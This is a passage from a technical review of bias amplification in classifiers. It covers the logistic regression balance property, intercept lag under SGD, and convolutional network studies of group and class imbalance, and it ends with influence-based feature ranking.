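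Actuaries call this the balance property, since an insurer needs its premiums to add up to the right total. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, credits the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn and stresses that it concerns only the fitting procedure, however the data arose. The property generally fails if the model keeps the same loss but converts scores into probabilities with a function other than the logistic one. It also requires a free intercept. Many training methods add a penalty that shrinks the weights, but the property still holds as long as the penalty excludes the intercept.

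Training must also reach the minimum of the loss. Wüthrich (2022) tested this in *The balance property in neural network modelling*, using 610,212 French motor insurance policies, of which 5.007% had at least one claim. The average prediction from logistic regression matched that rate exactly. He then trained a small neural network by SGD and stopped early to prevent overfitting, which is common practice. Three runs from different random starting points gave average predictions of 5.14%, 4.80% and 4.92%, and the averages from fifty runs ranged from about 4.5% to 5.6%. Refitting only the network's final layer as a logistic regression restored the exact match, and in the three runs reported in detail it also slightly reduced the loss on new policies.

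The check helps to locate amplification, because B splits into two parts:

B = (average probability − p*) + (predicted share − average probability)

The first part is zero on the training data, with p* replaced by the training share, for a logistic regression that has converged with a free intercept. If it isn't zero, training stopped too soon or something constrained the intercept. The second part comes from applying the threshold.

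Everything in the second part is necessary for accuracy only if the individual probabilities are right, and the check covers only their average. A model that gives too much weight to weak features can pass the check on the training data and still have probabilities that are badly off for particular cases. When there are more features than examples, a model can often fit every training label perfectly, which makes the averages agree trivially. The average may also differ from the true share on new data, so the comparison is worth repeating there.

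### How far "unavoidable" goes

Leino and colleagues are right that the optimal classifier's bias amplification is unavoidable if their Gaussian assumptions hold and the aim is the lowest error rate.

The argument changes when the two kinds of error have different costs. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational to act on the less probable class. A bank may do well to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost far more than an annoyed customer. If correct answers cost nothing, the best threshold on the probability of class 1 is

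cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The best threshold is 0.50 when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. In the example with p* = 0.75 and D = 1, B was zero at a threshold of 0.65, which is the best threshold when a false positive is about 1.9 times as bad as a false negative. For a user who weighs errors this way, removing the amplification is an improvement. When a false positive is three times as bad, the best threshold is 0.75, the classifier predicts class 1 in only 60% of cases, and B is −0.15. The amplification is therefore unavoidable only for users who weigh both kinds of error equally, which few people in medicine or lending would do.

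The error rate also doesn't measure what happens to the predictions afterwards. Taori and Hashimoto studied models whose answers end up in the next round of training data. In the first round, the most accurate rule labels every picture of a health worker "nurse". If people add as many pictures labelled this way as the original set contained, the data for the second round gets worse, because the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%.

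D can change too, because it depends on the available features. The nurses and doctors in the example would be easy to separate if the pictures showed their name badges. At p* = 0.75, raising D from 1 to 2 cuts B from 0.14 to 0.04 and adds almost ten points of accuracy. Of the remedies considered here, only better features reduce B and also improve accuracy.

There is also some evidence that neural networks don't behave like the optimal classifier. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained several kinds of model until they made no errors on an unbalanced set of small photographs in ten classes. The models' error rates on new pictures ranged from 9% to 41%, yet their predicted class shares stayed close to the true ones. In another test, they relabelled a random portion of one class as a second class. An optimal classifier would never predict the false label for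 that class until it made up half of the class's labels, and would always predict it after that. The network instead predicted the false label at roughly the rate at which it occurred in training, which preserved the proportions but reduced accuracy, much like the rule that calls a random two thirds of the health workers nurses. So when a network of this kind does over-predict the common class, the formula alone is weak evidence that the excess is unavoidable.

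## How a linear model comes to overweight weak features

To isolate the amplification that training adds, Leino and colleagues used artificial data with equally common classes and equal spreads, for which the most accurate rule has a B of zero. Logistic regression trained by SGD over-predicted one class, which they attributed to excessive weights on weak features. The amplification is clear, but its cause is less certain, because in at least one of their datasets an intercept that stayed near zero would have produced almost exactly the reported figures.

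### Data in which nearly every feature points one way

A feature points towards class 1 if its average is higher in class 1 than in class 0, and towards class 0 if its average is lower. Data have feature asymmetry when more features point one way than the other. The synthetic data are an extreme case, with one strong feature for each class and all the weak features pointing to class 1:

| Feature | Average in class 0 | Average in class 1 | Variance within each class |
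|---|---|---|---|
| First strong feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second strong feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each weak feature | 0 | 1 | more than 1 |

A weak feature's averages in the two classes are as far apart as a strong feature's, but its values are more scattered. The optimal weight for a feature is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. The weight is 1 for the first strong feature, −1 for the second, and 1/3 for a weak feature with a variance of 3.

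Many weak features together can separate the classes well. One version of the data has 1,000 weak features, each with a variance of 3, which makes the class separation D = √(1 + 1 + 1000/3), or about 18.3. With that separation, the best classifier makes practically no errors. A rule that used only the two strong features would be right 76% of the time. The trained model was right 74.9% of the time, slightly less often than that rule, and had a B of 24.1 percentage points.

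### What the experiments found

Leino and colleagues trained models on 100, 500 and 1,000 cases and averaged the results over 100 runs. They first varied the number of weak features while keeping the variance of those features at 10. B rose as they added weak features and was smaller with more training cases.

They then fixed the number of features at 256 and changed the variance. Features with low variance caused little amplification even though nearly all of them pointed to class 1, so asymmetry alone was not enough. With larger training sets, it took higher variance to produce amplification. At very high variances B fell again, because the models gave the noisy features less weight.

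The last experiment compared the learned weights on weak features with the optimal ones. The learned weights were too large, especially for noisier features, and the excess shrank as the training set grew. According to the paper, this overweighting causes the amplification because random variation in the overweighted features pushes many class 0 cases over the threshold.

The comparison of weights is limited because it uses their absolute size, and doubling every weight and the intercept changes no prediction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps increasing the weights without limit when a linear model can classify every training case correctly. A model with 256 features and 100 cases can normally do so. Part of the measured excess may therefore be an overall increase in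 the size of the weights that has no effect on B.

The paper's real datasets also give little support to asymmetry as a predictor. In the prostate dataset, only 44.4% of the features point to class 1, but the model predicted class 1 for about 98% of cases when the true share was 51%. In pc/mac, the real dataset with the greatest asymmetry, 60.6% of the features point to class 1, but B was only 1.6 points. These cases don't refute the explanation, because a simple count ignores how informative each feature is, but they do show that counting features is a poor way to predict how much a model will amplify bias.

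### The same model, trained differently

An appendix to the paper compares training methods on the same kind of synthetic data. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes, showed the same amplification when trained with SGD. Three other loss functions gave nearly the same results with SGD.

Logistic regression trained by L-BFGS amplified bias less, and on fewer data configurations. L-BFGS uses the whole training set at every step and estimates how the slope of the loss is changing. An SVM trained by sequential minimal optimisation (SMO) showed little amplification. SMO adjusts the importance of two training examples at a time and computes the intercept directly from conditions the solution must satisfy.

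An SVM amplified bias when trained with SGD but hardly at all with SMO, so the loss function can't be the main cause. Something about how SGD fits the model matters, but the methods differ in several ways, including how close they come to a final solution and how they set the intercept. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

SGD may have stopped before converging. Leino and colleagues used scikit-learn's SGDClassifier. In a release from around that time, the documentation page *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier* gives a default of five passes over the training data. The user guide, *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimates that SGD converges after processing about a million examples, which would take 1,000 passes over a training set of 1,000. The paper doesn't report how many passes its linear models made.

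### How much a missing intercept would explain

The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the data with 1,000 weak features of variance 3 and replaces SGD's many small steps with a single step based on the average over all training cases. For simplicity, it assumes that the training-set averages equal the true ones.

1. The weights and the intercept start at zero, so every case gets a probability of 1/2. The error is +1/2 for each class 0 case and −1/2 for each class 1 case.
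2. The weight on feature j changes by the step size times (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)/4. Apart from a common factor, the new weights are 1 and −1 for the strong features and 1 for every weak feature.
3. The intercept changes in proportion to the average error. The classes are equally common, so the errors cancel and the intercept stays at zero.
4. In class 0 the scores now average −1, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 3000), or about 54.8. This puts 49.3% of them above zero. In class 1 the scores average 1,001, and practically all are above zero.

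The model is right in 75.4% of cases and B is 24.6 points, compared with the reported 74.9% and 24.1 points. The types of error also match. The reported figures imply that false positives were 24.6% of all cases and false negatives 0.5%, so the trained model mislabelled about 49% of class 0 and 1% of class 1.

Step 2 also shows how the overweighting arises. The first training step depends only on the differences between averages, so it gives weak and strong features equal weight. A weak feature should have one third of the weight of a strong one if its variance is 3, and one tenth if its variance is 10. Only later steps can correct for the variances, so Leino and colleagues are right that early training gives weak features too much weight relative to strong ones.

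However, this does little harm here if the intercept is suitable. The optimal weights require an intercept of about −167, and the weights from step 2 require one of −500. Combining both sets of weights with both kinds of intercept gives these results:

| Weights | Intercept | B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0 | 24.6 points | 75.4% |
| Optimal | 0 | 23.9 points | 76.1% |
| After one step | −500 | 0 | almost 100% |
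| Optimal | −167 | 0 | almost 100% |

Even perfect weights leave nearly all the amplification in place if the intercept is zero, while weights that favour weak features threefold cause none if the intercept is suitable. The reported B of 24.1 points lies between the values in the first two rows, so we can't tell from it whether the weights were wrong. But it suggests that the intercept was much too close to zero for the model's weights.

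### Why the intercept would lag

In an SGD step, each weight changes by its feature's value times the change in the intercept. For a typical class 0 case in these data, the squared feature values add up to about 3,000, so the weight changes move that case's score about 3,000 times as far as the intercept change does.

Most of the correction doesn't help with other cases. The weak features average zero in class 0, so a change fitted to one case's random values raises the scores of some class 0 cases and lowers others, while reducing the intercept would lower all their scores. If there are more features than training cases, the model can learn every training label through these case-by-case corrections while its intercept stays near zero.

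This may explain why B depended on the variance. With 256 weak features, the squared values add up to about 260 at a variance of 1 and about 2,560 at a variance of 10, so the intercept gets a larger share of each correction when the features are less noisy. Very noisy features should get almost no weight, so the optimal intercept is close to zero and omitting it makes little difference. More training cases make it harder to fit each one individually, which would explain why B shrank as the training set grew.

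Longer training may not solve the problem. Soudry and colleagues also considered the usual way of adding an intercept, as the weight on a constant feature equal to 1. When some linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, gradient descent then tends towards the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² + b², with every training case on the correct side by a margin of at least 1

A standard SVM minimises only ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, so it does not penalise the intercept. Gradient descent in effect penalises a large intercept, even though the loss contains no such penalty. It approaches the penalised solution slowly, and the remaining distance shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps.

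Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, give a more general version in which the weights and the intercept have different step sizes. The penalty becomes ρb², where

ρ = (step size for the weights / step size for the intercept)²

Training the intercept ten times as fast therefore cuts its penalty to one hundredth. They also approximate the final solution from the average similarity between training cases. Applied roughly to 100 cases of the synthetic data, this approximation gives a final B of about 22 points with equal step sizes and close to zero with the faster intercept. The standard SVM solution, which has a free intercept, also has a B close to zero, consistent with the SMO result. These three figures are estimates made here for comparison and come from neither paper.

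### Two explanations and a way to separate them

The two explanations are compatible, since a lagging intercept can also distort the weights. *How to Train Your Intercept* (Larsson and Bjerre, 2026) gives an example with 30 cases, four of them positive, and one feature. At the starting point, the gradient for the feature's weight is 0.256. If the intercept first moves to its best value for that weight, the gradient falls to 0.035, so most of the original gradient came from the misplaced intercept.

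Larsson and Bjerre tested faster intercept updates with coordinate descent, a method that changes one weight at a time. On simulated data with a baseline rate of 99% positive cases, a cautious intercept update needed about 15 times as many passes over the data as one that adapts to the current slope. On a balanced real dataset called gisette, the two needed the same number. The gisette result doesn't count against the intercept explanation for the synthetic data, because the simulations had standardised features and their lag came from unequal classes, while the synthetic data has equal classes and weak features that average 0.5.

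Subtracting each feature's overall average, called centring, should remove the lag in the synthetic data. If the one-step calculation starts from centred features, the scores average −501 in class 0 and +501 in class 1, with the same standard deviation of 54.8. A threshold of zero then separates the classes almost perfectly, so the intercept doesn't need to change. The weights are the same as before, including the excess on the weak features.

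Research on centring has mostly measured the speed of training. In *A Convergence Analysis of Log-Linear Training*, Wiesler and Ney showed mathematically that features with averages far from zero slow the training of logistic models. On images of handwritten digits, L-BFGS took 513 passes with the raw pixels and 116 after they normalised each pixel's average and variance. L-BFGS may therefore also stop too soon on uncentred data, which could explain why it showed less amplification.

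Wiesler, Richard and colleagues built centring into SGD in *Mean-Normalized Stochastic Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning*. Their update multiplies the intercept's gradient by 1 plus the sum of the squared feature averages, and adjusts the weights to match. On the synthetic data this factor would be about 250. In speech recognition, the method reduced training error faster than ordinary SGD. It lowered the word error rate on test data from 25.7% to 24.2% in one compressed network, but raised it from 24.7% to 25.5% in the full-sized network. None of these three studies measured B, so they support the mechanism without showing how much amplification it causes.

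Subtracting 1 from every weak feature could be a simple way to tell the explanations apart. This changes neither the features' direction nor their variance, so the asymmetry stays the same. If asymmetry and overweighting determine the direction of the errors, the model should still over-predict class 1. But with a zero intercept, the scores now average about zero in class 1 and −1,001 in class 0, so the model misses half of class 1 and B becomes about −25 points. Leino and colleagues do not report this test or any test of centring.

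Until someone runs such a test, the intercept is the simpler explanation for the results on the synthetic dataset with 1,000 weak features. This explanation is less certain for the real datasets. A misplaced intercept could produce the near-constant predictions on the prostate data, but checking this would require the features' averages, which the paper doesn't give.

### Recognising the condition

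The risk is greatest when there are more features than training cases, as is common with genetic measurements. The model can then fit the training data perfectly even with a badly placed intercept, so high training accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. One sign of it is that nearly all the errors on new data put cases in the same class. In the synthetic example, the model got almost all of class 1 right but only half of class 0.

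Counts, concentrations and pixel values can't be negative, so their averages are above zero unless someone has centred them. Scikit-learn's documentation recommends that features have an average of zero and a variance of one when SGD uses its default step sizes.

Centring is awkward for sparse data such as word counts, where most values are zero and software saves time by skipping them. *Linear Learning with Sparse Data* (2016) describes how to fold the subtraction into the intercept instead, which leaves the stored features unchanged. According to scikit-learn's user guide, SGDClassifier also multiplies the intercept's step size by 0.01 for sparse data, because the intercept changes more often than the weights. If Mor and Carmon's result carries over to this setting, the smaller step size makes the implicit penalty on the intercept 10,000 times as large as it would be with equal step sizes.

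The number of passes is also worth checking, especially if it was left at a default setting. If B keeps falling with more passes, training stopped too early. The intercept isn't necessarily the cause, since short training can amplify bias in other ways when groups are unequal in size. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on data in which about 3% of the pictures belonged to the minority. Starting from a solution learned from the majority alone, the network took 469 further passes on average to reach the solution for the full data, even though the distance between the two solutions was only 0.6% of the overall size of the weights.

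Running the average-probability check on new cases gives more direct evidence about the intercept. In the synthetic example, a model with large weights and no intercept would give new cases an average probability of class 1 near 75%, although the true share is 50%. If the check fails and retraining on centred features with the same settings greatly reduces B, that points to the intercept. If B hardly changes, overweighted features are the more likely cause.

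## How convolutional networks amplify a bias

A convolutional network learns its features as well as the weights on them, so its errors also depend on which features it learns first and how many it can represent. Most of the experiments are about group-level amplification. Network size, the amount of data and the length of training all affect how much the network amplifies a bias, and increasing them doesn't always reduce the amplification.

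### A bias set by hand

Hall and colleagues created two groups by inverting the colours of some images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion adds almost no new visual detail, and networks detect it easily, with 100% accuracy on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 96% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). To get a two-class task, the researchers randomly labelled half of the original classes positive and the rest negative. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

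A parameter ε, between 0 and 1/2, set how strongly group was linked to class. The researchers inverted the colours of each positive image with probability 1/2 − ε and of each negative image with probability 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones keep their normal colours, so 80% of the normal images are positive. The researchers trained residual networks, a common kind of convolutional network in which shortcuts carry information past some layers, usually for 500 passes over the data. They averaged each result over 20 to 50 networks and measured amplification on test images with Wang and Russakovsky's A→T score.

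At ε = 0.3, a network that classified images by inversion alone would call every normal image positive. This would raise the positive share of normal images from 80% to 100%, for a score of 0.20. A network whose errors had nothing to do with inversion would weaken the link between inversion and label. If it were wrong on 10% of all images, that share would fall from 80% to 74%, for a score of −0.06. An imperfect network with a score of zero must therefore make enough errors that depend on inversion to offset the effect of the others.

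The networks amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε. Amplification usually increased with ε until the link between inversion and class was nearly perfect. The A→T score showed no amplification at ε = 0, but it can't detect any when the data contain no link. At ε = 1/2, where inversion determines the class completely, the score was zero on Fashion MNIST and negative on CIFAR-100. Hall and colleagues attribute the negative score to images whose inversion the network failed to recognise.

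### Network size, weight decay and the amount of data

On CIFAR-100, the researchers varied the network's depth from 8 to 110 layers and its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, from 0.00001 to 0.01. In each case, amplification was high in networks with little capacity (few layers, few channels or strong weight decay), lowest at intermediate capacity, and higher again in the networks with the most capacity.

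Hall and colleagues suggest a different reason for each side of the V. A small network can extract only easy features, such as inversion. A large network can extract features of both the class and the group, and it can use the group to make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training loss.

Some of the amplification in the left arm may be necessary for the best accuracy. Among normal images at ε = 0.3, the prior probability of the positive class is 0.8, so the formula for the Bayes-optimal classifier applies if the class features are Gaussian. The optimal classifier has an A→T score of 0.14 when the class separation is 1 (69% accuracy without the inversion clue), and 0.01 when the separation is 3 (93% accuracy). A small network that extracts poor class features would therefore amplify the bias even if it used those features optimally.

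This can't explain why amplification rises in the deeper and wider networks, where accuracy kept rising with size. When total errors fall but amplification rises, the network must be removing more errors on typical images, which fit the link between group and class, than on atypical ones. The best rule would remove more errors on atypical images as its class features improved, so the extra amplification in these larger networks seems to come from training.

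Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, and bias amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Tuning for accuracy alone would select a weight decay about a third as strong as the one that minimises amplification.

The researchers trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller sets, so every network received the same number of weight updates. As the amount of data increased, accuracy rose steadily, while amplification rose and then fell. Their explanation is that a network with very little data overfits, learning chance patterns in its sample instead of the real link between inversion and class. Many of its errors would then be unrelated to the group and would lower the amplification score, as in the example with 10% errors. A low score from a small training set therefore doesn't show that the model is good.

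Overconfidence was a poor proxy for bias amplification. As networks grew from small to medium, they became more overconfident, but amplification fell. The two rose together only in the larger networks.

### Early training and the easier signal

Amplification was strongest early in training. With ε = 0.3, the 110-layer networks quickly became accurate on typical images, while accuracy on atypical ones started very low and rose slowly. Amplification declined as accuracy on atypical images improved, but it rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the step size, including near the end of training.

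Hall and colleagues suspected that the networks learned inversion first because it was easier to recognise than the class. They tested this by swapping the roles, so that the networks predicted whether an image was inverted, while the object in it defined the group. The networks now weakened the bias early in training, but most of this effect disappeared later.

Another test varied the difficulty gradually. Each image blended two pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes that Leino and colleagues also used to test feature removal. One picture showed the class and the other showed the group, and a parameter η set the weight of the group picture. Networks weakened the bias when the group picture was faint. The score climbed once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values of η.

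Swapping the roles gives better evidence about training than blending the images, because the effect changes over time within the same networks. Part of the rise in the blended images is unavoidable, because at η = 1 only the group picture is visible and the most accurate rule is to guess the class from the group.

Recent theory supports the idea that networks learn the easier signal first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small nonlinear network trained by SGD. The true class depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input is a spurious feature, which correlates with the class but does not determine it. They proved that the network learns the spurious feature first, and exponentially fast. Its accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the spurious feature matches the class and 0% on examples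 where it does not, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the spurious feature.

The full result applies only when the share of atypical cases shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but retains the spurious feature, which is closer to what happened with the inverted images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that frequent, strong spurious features get a similar head start in a linearised model of a network.

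### Accuracy gaps in balanced data

A network can also be less accurate on one group than another when the groups are the same size and have the same mix of classes. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured the accuracy gap between two groups, first with a separate model trained on each group, which shows how much harder one group is for that type of model, and then with one model trained on both. Their amplification factor k is the second gap divided by the first, so a value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap.

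Each group was a pair of CIFAR-100 classes. In one task, the easy group was flowers versus aquatic mammals, and the hard group was medium-sized mammals versus carnivores. Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for an 18-layer residual network and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older design. The simpler models had poor accuracy overall, so LeNet's low k is not a reason to prefer it.

Wider residual networks had a k closer to 1. The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled just above 1. Weight decay made almost no difference.

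Bell and Sagun also found the effect in FairFace, a set of face photographs, after equalising the size and age mix of its racial groups. The jointly trained network was worst at estimating age for faces that annotators had labelled Black. The gaps between this group and all but one of the others were wider than predicted from separate training.

This is consistent with the score of zero that Hall and colleagues found at ε = 0, because their score measures how often each group receives each label, while k measures how often the predictions are correct.

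### A theory built on random features

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) explains such gaps mathematically, using ridge regression as a simpler model in place of a network. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. In the paper's main version, a fixed random matrix first turns the d input features into m new numbers, and training sets only the weights on those numbers. This resembles a network with one hidden layer of m units, except that the hidden layer is linear and is not trained.

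Each of the two groups has its own spread of features, its own true weights and its own amount of noise in the labels. R is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values for a group, also averaged over possible training sets. The theory compares two gaps:

EDD = |R₂(model trained on group 2) − R₁(model trained on group 1)|

ODD = |R₂(joint model) − R₁(joint model)|

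ADD = ODD / EDD

EDD is the expected gap, ODD the observed gap, and ADD their ratio. Joint training amplifies the gap when ADD is above 1.

An invented example with one feature and unlimited data shows how a joint model can produce an error gap between two groups of equal size. The feature averages zero in both groups, with a variance of 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and its true weight is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 2. Separate models fit both weights exactly, so there is no gap. A joint model must use one weight for both groups. The best choice is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/3 = 4/3, which is closer to group 1's weight because group 1 has larger feature values, so the same error in the weight produces larger squared errors there. The error is then 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 in group 1 and 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44 in group 2.

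With limited data, model size also matters. When there are more features than training cases, the gap in the joint model peaks where the model's size, m, equals the number of training cases. The gap between separate models peaks at half that size, because each trains on half the data. ADD therefore dips at the smaller size and peaks at the larger one, partly because the joint model has a larger training set. Subramonian and colleagues argue that training set size is not the only cause, since ADD stays above 1 even in very large models when features outnumber cases. In large models, ADD is especially high when the numbers of features and cases are about equal.

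The effect of training time can be studied by treating a run of length t, roughly, as ridge regression with λ = 1/t. With a short run or a strong penalty, ADD is close to 1. As training continues, ADD rises and levels off in models with more parameters than training cases, and falls below 1 in models with fewer.

For large models, this is the reverse of the early peak in real networks. One likely reason is that all features in these simulations vary equally within a group, so none is quicker to learn than the others. The theory is more useful for understanding how groups compete within a fitted model than for deciding when to stop training a network. Subramonian and colleagues note that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks.

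They also trained a convolutional network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour was assigned at random and defined the groups, and they flipped 5% of the red training labels and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicted that joint training would shrink the gap, and it did. The wrong labels hurt the accuracy of a network trained only on green digits, while the joint network could apply what it learned from the red digits to the green ones because both groups followed the same rule, unlike the groups in the one-feature example.

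### How a small group falls behind

Bachoc and colleagues study groups of very unequal size. They split the training loss into a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, both divided by the total number of cases, so a small minority contributes little to the sum. They call a solution for L₁ alone "stereotypical" and a solution for the whole loss "representative".

Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

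1. Wherever L₁ is nearly flat, its curvature is at least δ in every direction.
2. The curvature of both parts changes gradually as the weights change.
3. The slope and curvature of L₀ never exceed a small number τ, which must be below δ/8 and some other limits.

Each stereotypical solution is then paired with exactly one representative solution, at most 4τ/δ away. Almost everywhere else, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, so training mostly reduces the majority's loss until the model is close to a stereotypical solution.

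They also give a lower bound on the extra training needed from there. If a run passes through the stereotypical solution, reducing its remaining distance to the representative one to a fraction r takes a time of at least

(1/Λ) × log(1/r)

where Λ is the largest curvature of the total loss. This bound is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to gradient descent approaching any solution and does not depend on the size of the minority. In the paper's simplest example, with a step size of 0.01, closing 99% of the distance takes about 450 steps when the minority has a hundredth of the majority's weight, and about 460 when it has a thousandth. The danger for a small minority is that this last stretch barely changes the total loss, so someone watching only overall results is likely to stop before it.

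Bachoc and colleagues measured this delay on CIFAR-10 by keeping only 1% of the images in one class, which left 50, and all 5,000 in each of the others. They counted the passes through the training data until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and then the further passes until accuracy on the rare class did too. For an 18-layer residual network, the extra training was 292% of the original amount. It ranged from 450% for the smallest network to 145% for the largest, and was zero when the class kept 80% of its images. Switching the training method to AdamW did not remove the delay.

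The 18-layer network classified almost none of the rare class correctly for about the first 60 passes. This would have little effect on class-level amplification. The class makes up only 0.11% of the training data, so a network that never predicted it would have a B of about a tenth of a percentage point for that class.

Most of these figures come from the training data, so they give only limited support to the advice to train for longer. For example, the paper tested XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on census records in which the minority was high-income women. With more trees, accuracy on this group rose from 55% to 85% in the training data but only from 53% to 60% on new cases, where almost all of the improvement came early. Overall accuracy on new cases fell by a percentage point.

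### Larger vision models in 2026

Measurements on much larger models show no reliable benefit from size alone. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without training them further. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, UrbanCars, the models had to identify the type of car in composite pictures where both the background and a nearby object can be misleading. Each model was scored by its accuracy on the combination of car, background and object where it did worst.

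Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general recognition test, but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data had a rank correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. When only model size increased, worst-group accuracy fell by 4.2 points on average, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so this is poor evidence that size lowers worst-group accuracy.

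Model size was more closely related to accuracy on pictures where the background and object both fitted the car (0.52) than on pictures where both were misleading (0.16). This resembles the right arm of the V, where extra capacity helped mostly with typical images.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, included models with up to 109 billion parameters. Across three Gemma 3 models of increasing size, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the average accuracy gap between groups was 10.5, 2.1 and 3.2 points. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the gap widened with size, from 3.9 to 7.3 points. For the smaller networks they trained themselves, the training method and whether the network was pretrained mattered more than depth or weight decay.

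*Melange* (2026) compares models' fairness scores on text and on images, and its results also differ between model families. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the drop in score from text to images shrank steadily as models got larger, from 0.345 to 0.098. The InternVL3.5 family had no clear trend, and its 38-billion-parameter model had the largest drop of any model tested, 0.525.

These three papers measure gaps in accuracy or fairness but do not compare predictions with the training data, so they do not show whether larger models amplify bias.

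### Where the results agree

The studies of amplification and delayed learning also measure different things:

| | What it measures | Larger model | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Link between group and predicted label, compared with the data | Falls, then rises | Falls from an early peak, with small rises later |
| Bell and Sagun | Accuracy gap in joint training, relative to separate training | Falls towards 1 with width | Falls from an early peak to just above 1 |
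| Subramonian and colleagues | The same ratio for squared error, in theory | Depends on the numbers of features and cases | Rises in large models, falls in small ones |
| Bachoc and colleagues | Extra training until the minority catches up | Shorter delay | Minority catches up on training data |

The experiments on networks agree most about early training, which favours whatever is easy or common. A wider network can reduce k and still strengthen the link between group and label, so the results on network size don't necessarily conflict. Weight decay mattered in only one of the three studies that varied it, so the evidence on its effect is weaker.

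### An order of checks

Training length is the best thing to check first, because networks of different sizes learn at different speeds and comparing half-trained ones can mislead. This check involves measuring accuracy on held-out images at regular intervals, separately for each combination of class and group. If accuracy on the atypical combinations is still rising when training ends, training stopped too early. If it has levelled off while training accuracy on them keeps rising, as in the XGBoost test, more passes through the data won't help. It is also useful to compare saved copies of the network from earlier in the run, since amplification can rise again near the end.

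The next step is to vary capacity by trying smaller and larger networks, and weaker and stronger weight decay, with several runs of each. If a larger network is more accurate and amplifies the bias less, the original probably lacked good class features. If accuracy and amplification both rise, the added capacity is helping mainly with typical images, and an intermediate size may be a better compromise.

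Collecting more data comes last because it usually costs the most. Training on half of the existing images, with twice as many passes, gives an idea of what more data would do. If amplification is lower with the full set than with half of it, more data will probably reduce it further. If it is higher, more data may improve accuracy but increase amplification for a while.

When accuracy differs between groups in balanced data, the new examples should come from the group with the lower accuracy. Bell and Sagun narrowed the FairFace gaps by using about 1.6 times as many images of Black faces as of each other group. Showing the existing images of Black faces twice as often also helped, but less. The capacity check needs repeating after adding a lot of data, because the best network size depends on the training set.

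## Computing influence and choosing features to remove

Removing features from a trained model requires a way to rank them and a rule for how many to drop. Leino and colleagues (2019) rank features by influence, so the ranking depends on the choices made in defining influence.

### The influence measure

In their 2018 paper on explaining image networks, Leino and colleagues start by splitting the network in two at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into a list of numbers z, and the second part, g, turns z into an output. Each number in z is the value of one unit.

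The user then picks an output, such as the score for "cat" or the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores. Finally, the user picks a set of inputs P, which can be a single picture, all the pictures of cats or the whole dataset. The influence of unit j is

χⱼ = the average, over inputs x in P, of ∂g/∂zⱼ at z = f(x)

The derivative ∂g/∂zⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when the value of unit j rises slightly and the other units in the layer stay the same.

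The choice of inputs matters if g is nonlinear. Suppose the output is zero when a unit's value is below 1, and rises one for one with the value above that. The derivative is 0 when the value is below 1 and 1 when the value is above 1. If 30% of pictures give the unit a value above 1, its influence is 0.3 over the whole dataset but 1 over those pictures alone.

### What the axioms establish

Leino and colleagues derive the formula from five axioms, three of which concern a model's inputs:

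1. In a linear model, the influence of an input is its weight.
2. If two models have the same derivative with respect to an input at every point that occurs in P, the input has the same influence on both.
3. If P is a mixture of several sets, the influence over P is the average of the influences over those sets, weighted by their shares.

Only the average derivative satisfies all three axioms. When P contains a single picture, we can construct a linear model whose weight on each input equals the network's derivative with respect to that input at that picture. By axiom 1, the input's influence on the linear model is that weight. The two models have the same derivative at the picture, so by axiom 2 the input has the same influence on the network. Any larger set is a mixture of single pictures, so by axiom 3 the influence is the average of the derivatives at those pictures.

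The other two axioms extend the result to internal units. A unit's influence must not depend on how the cut treats the other units, and a unit that perfectly predicts an input must have the same influence as that input.

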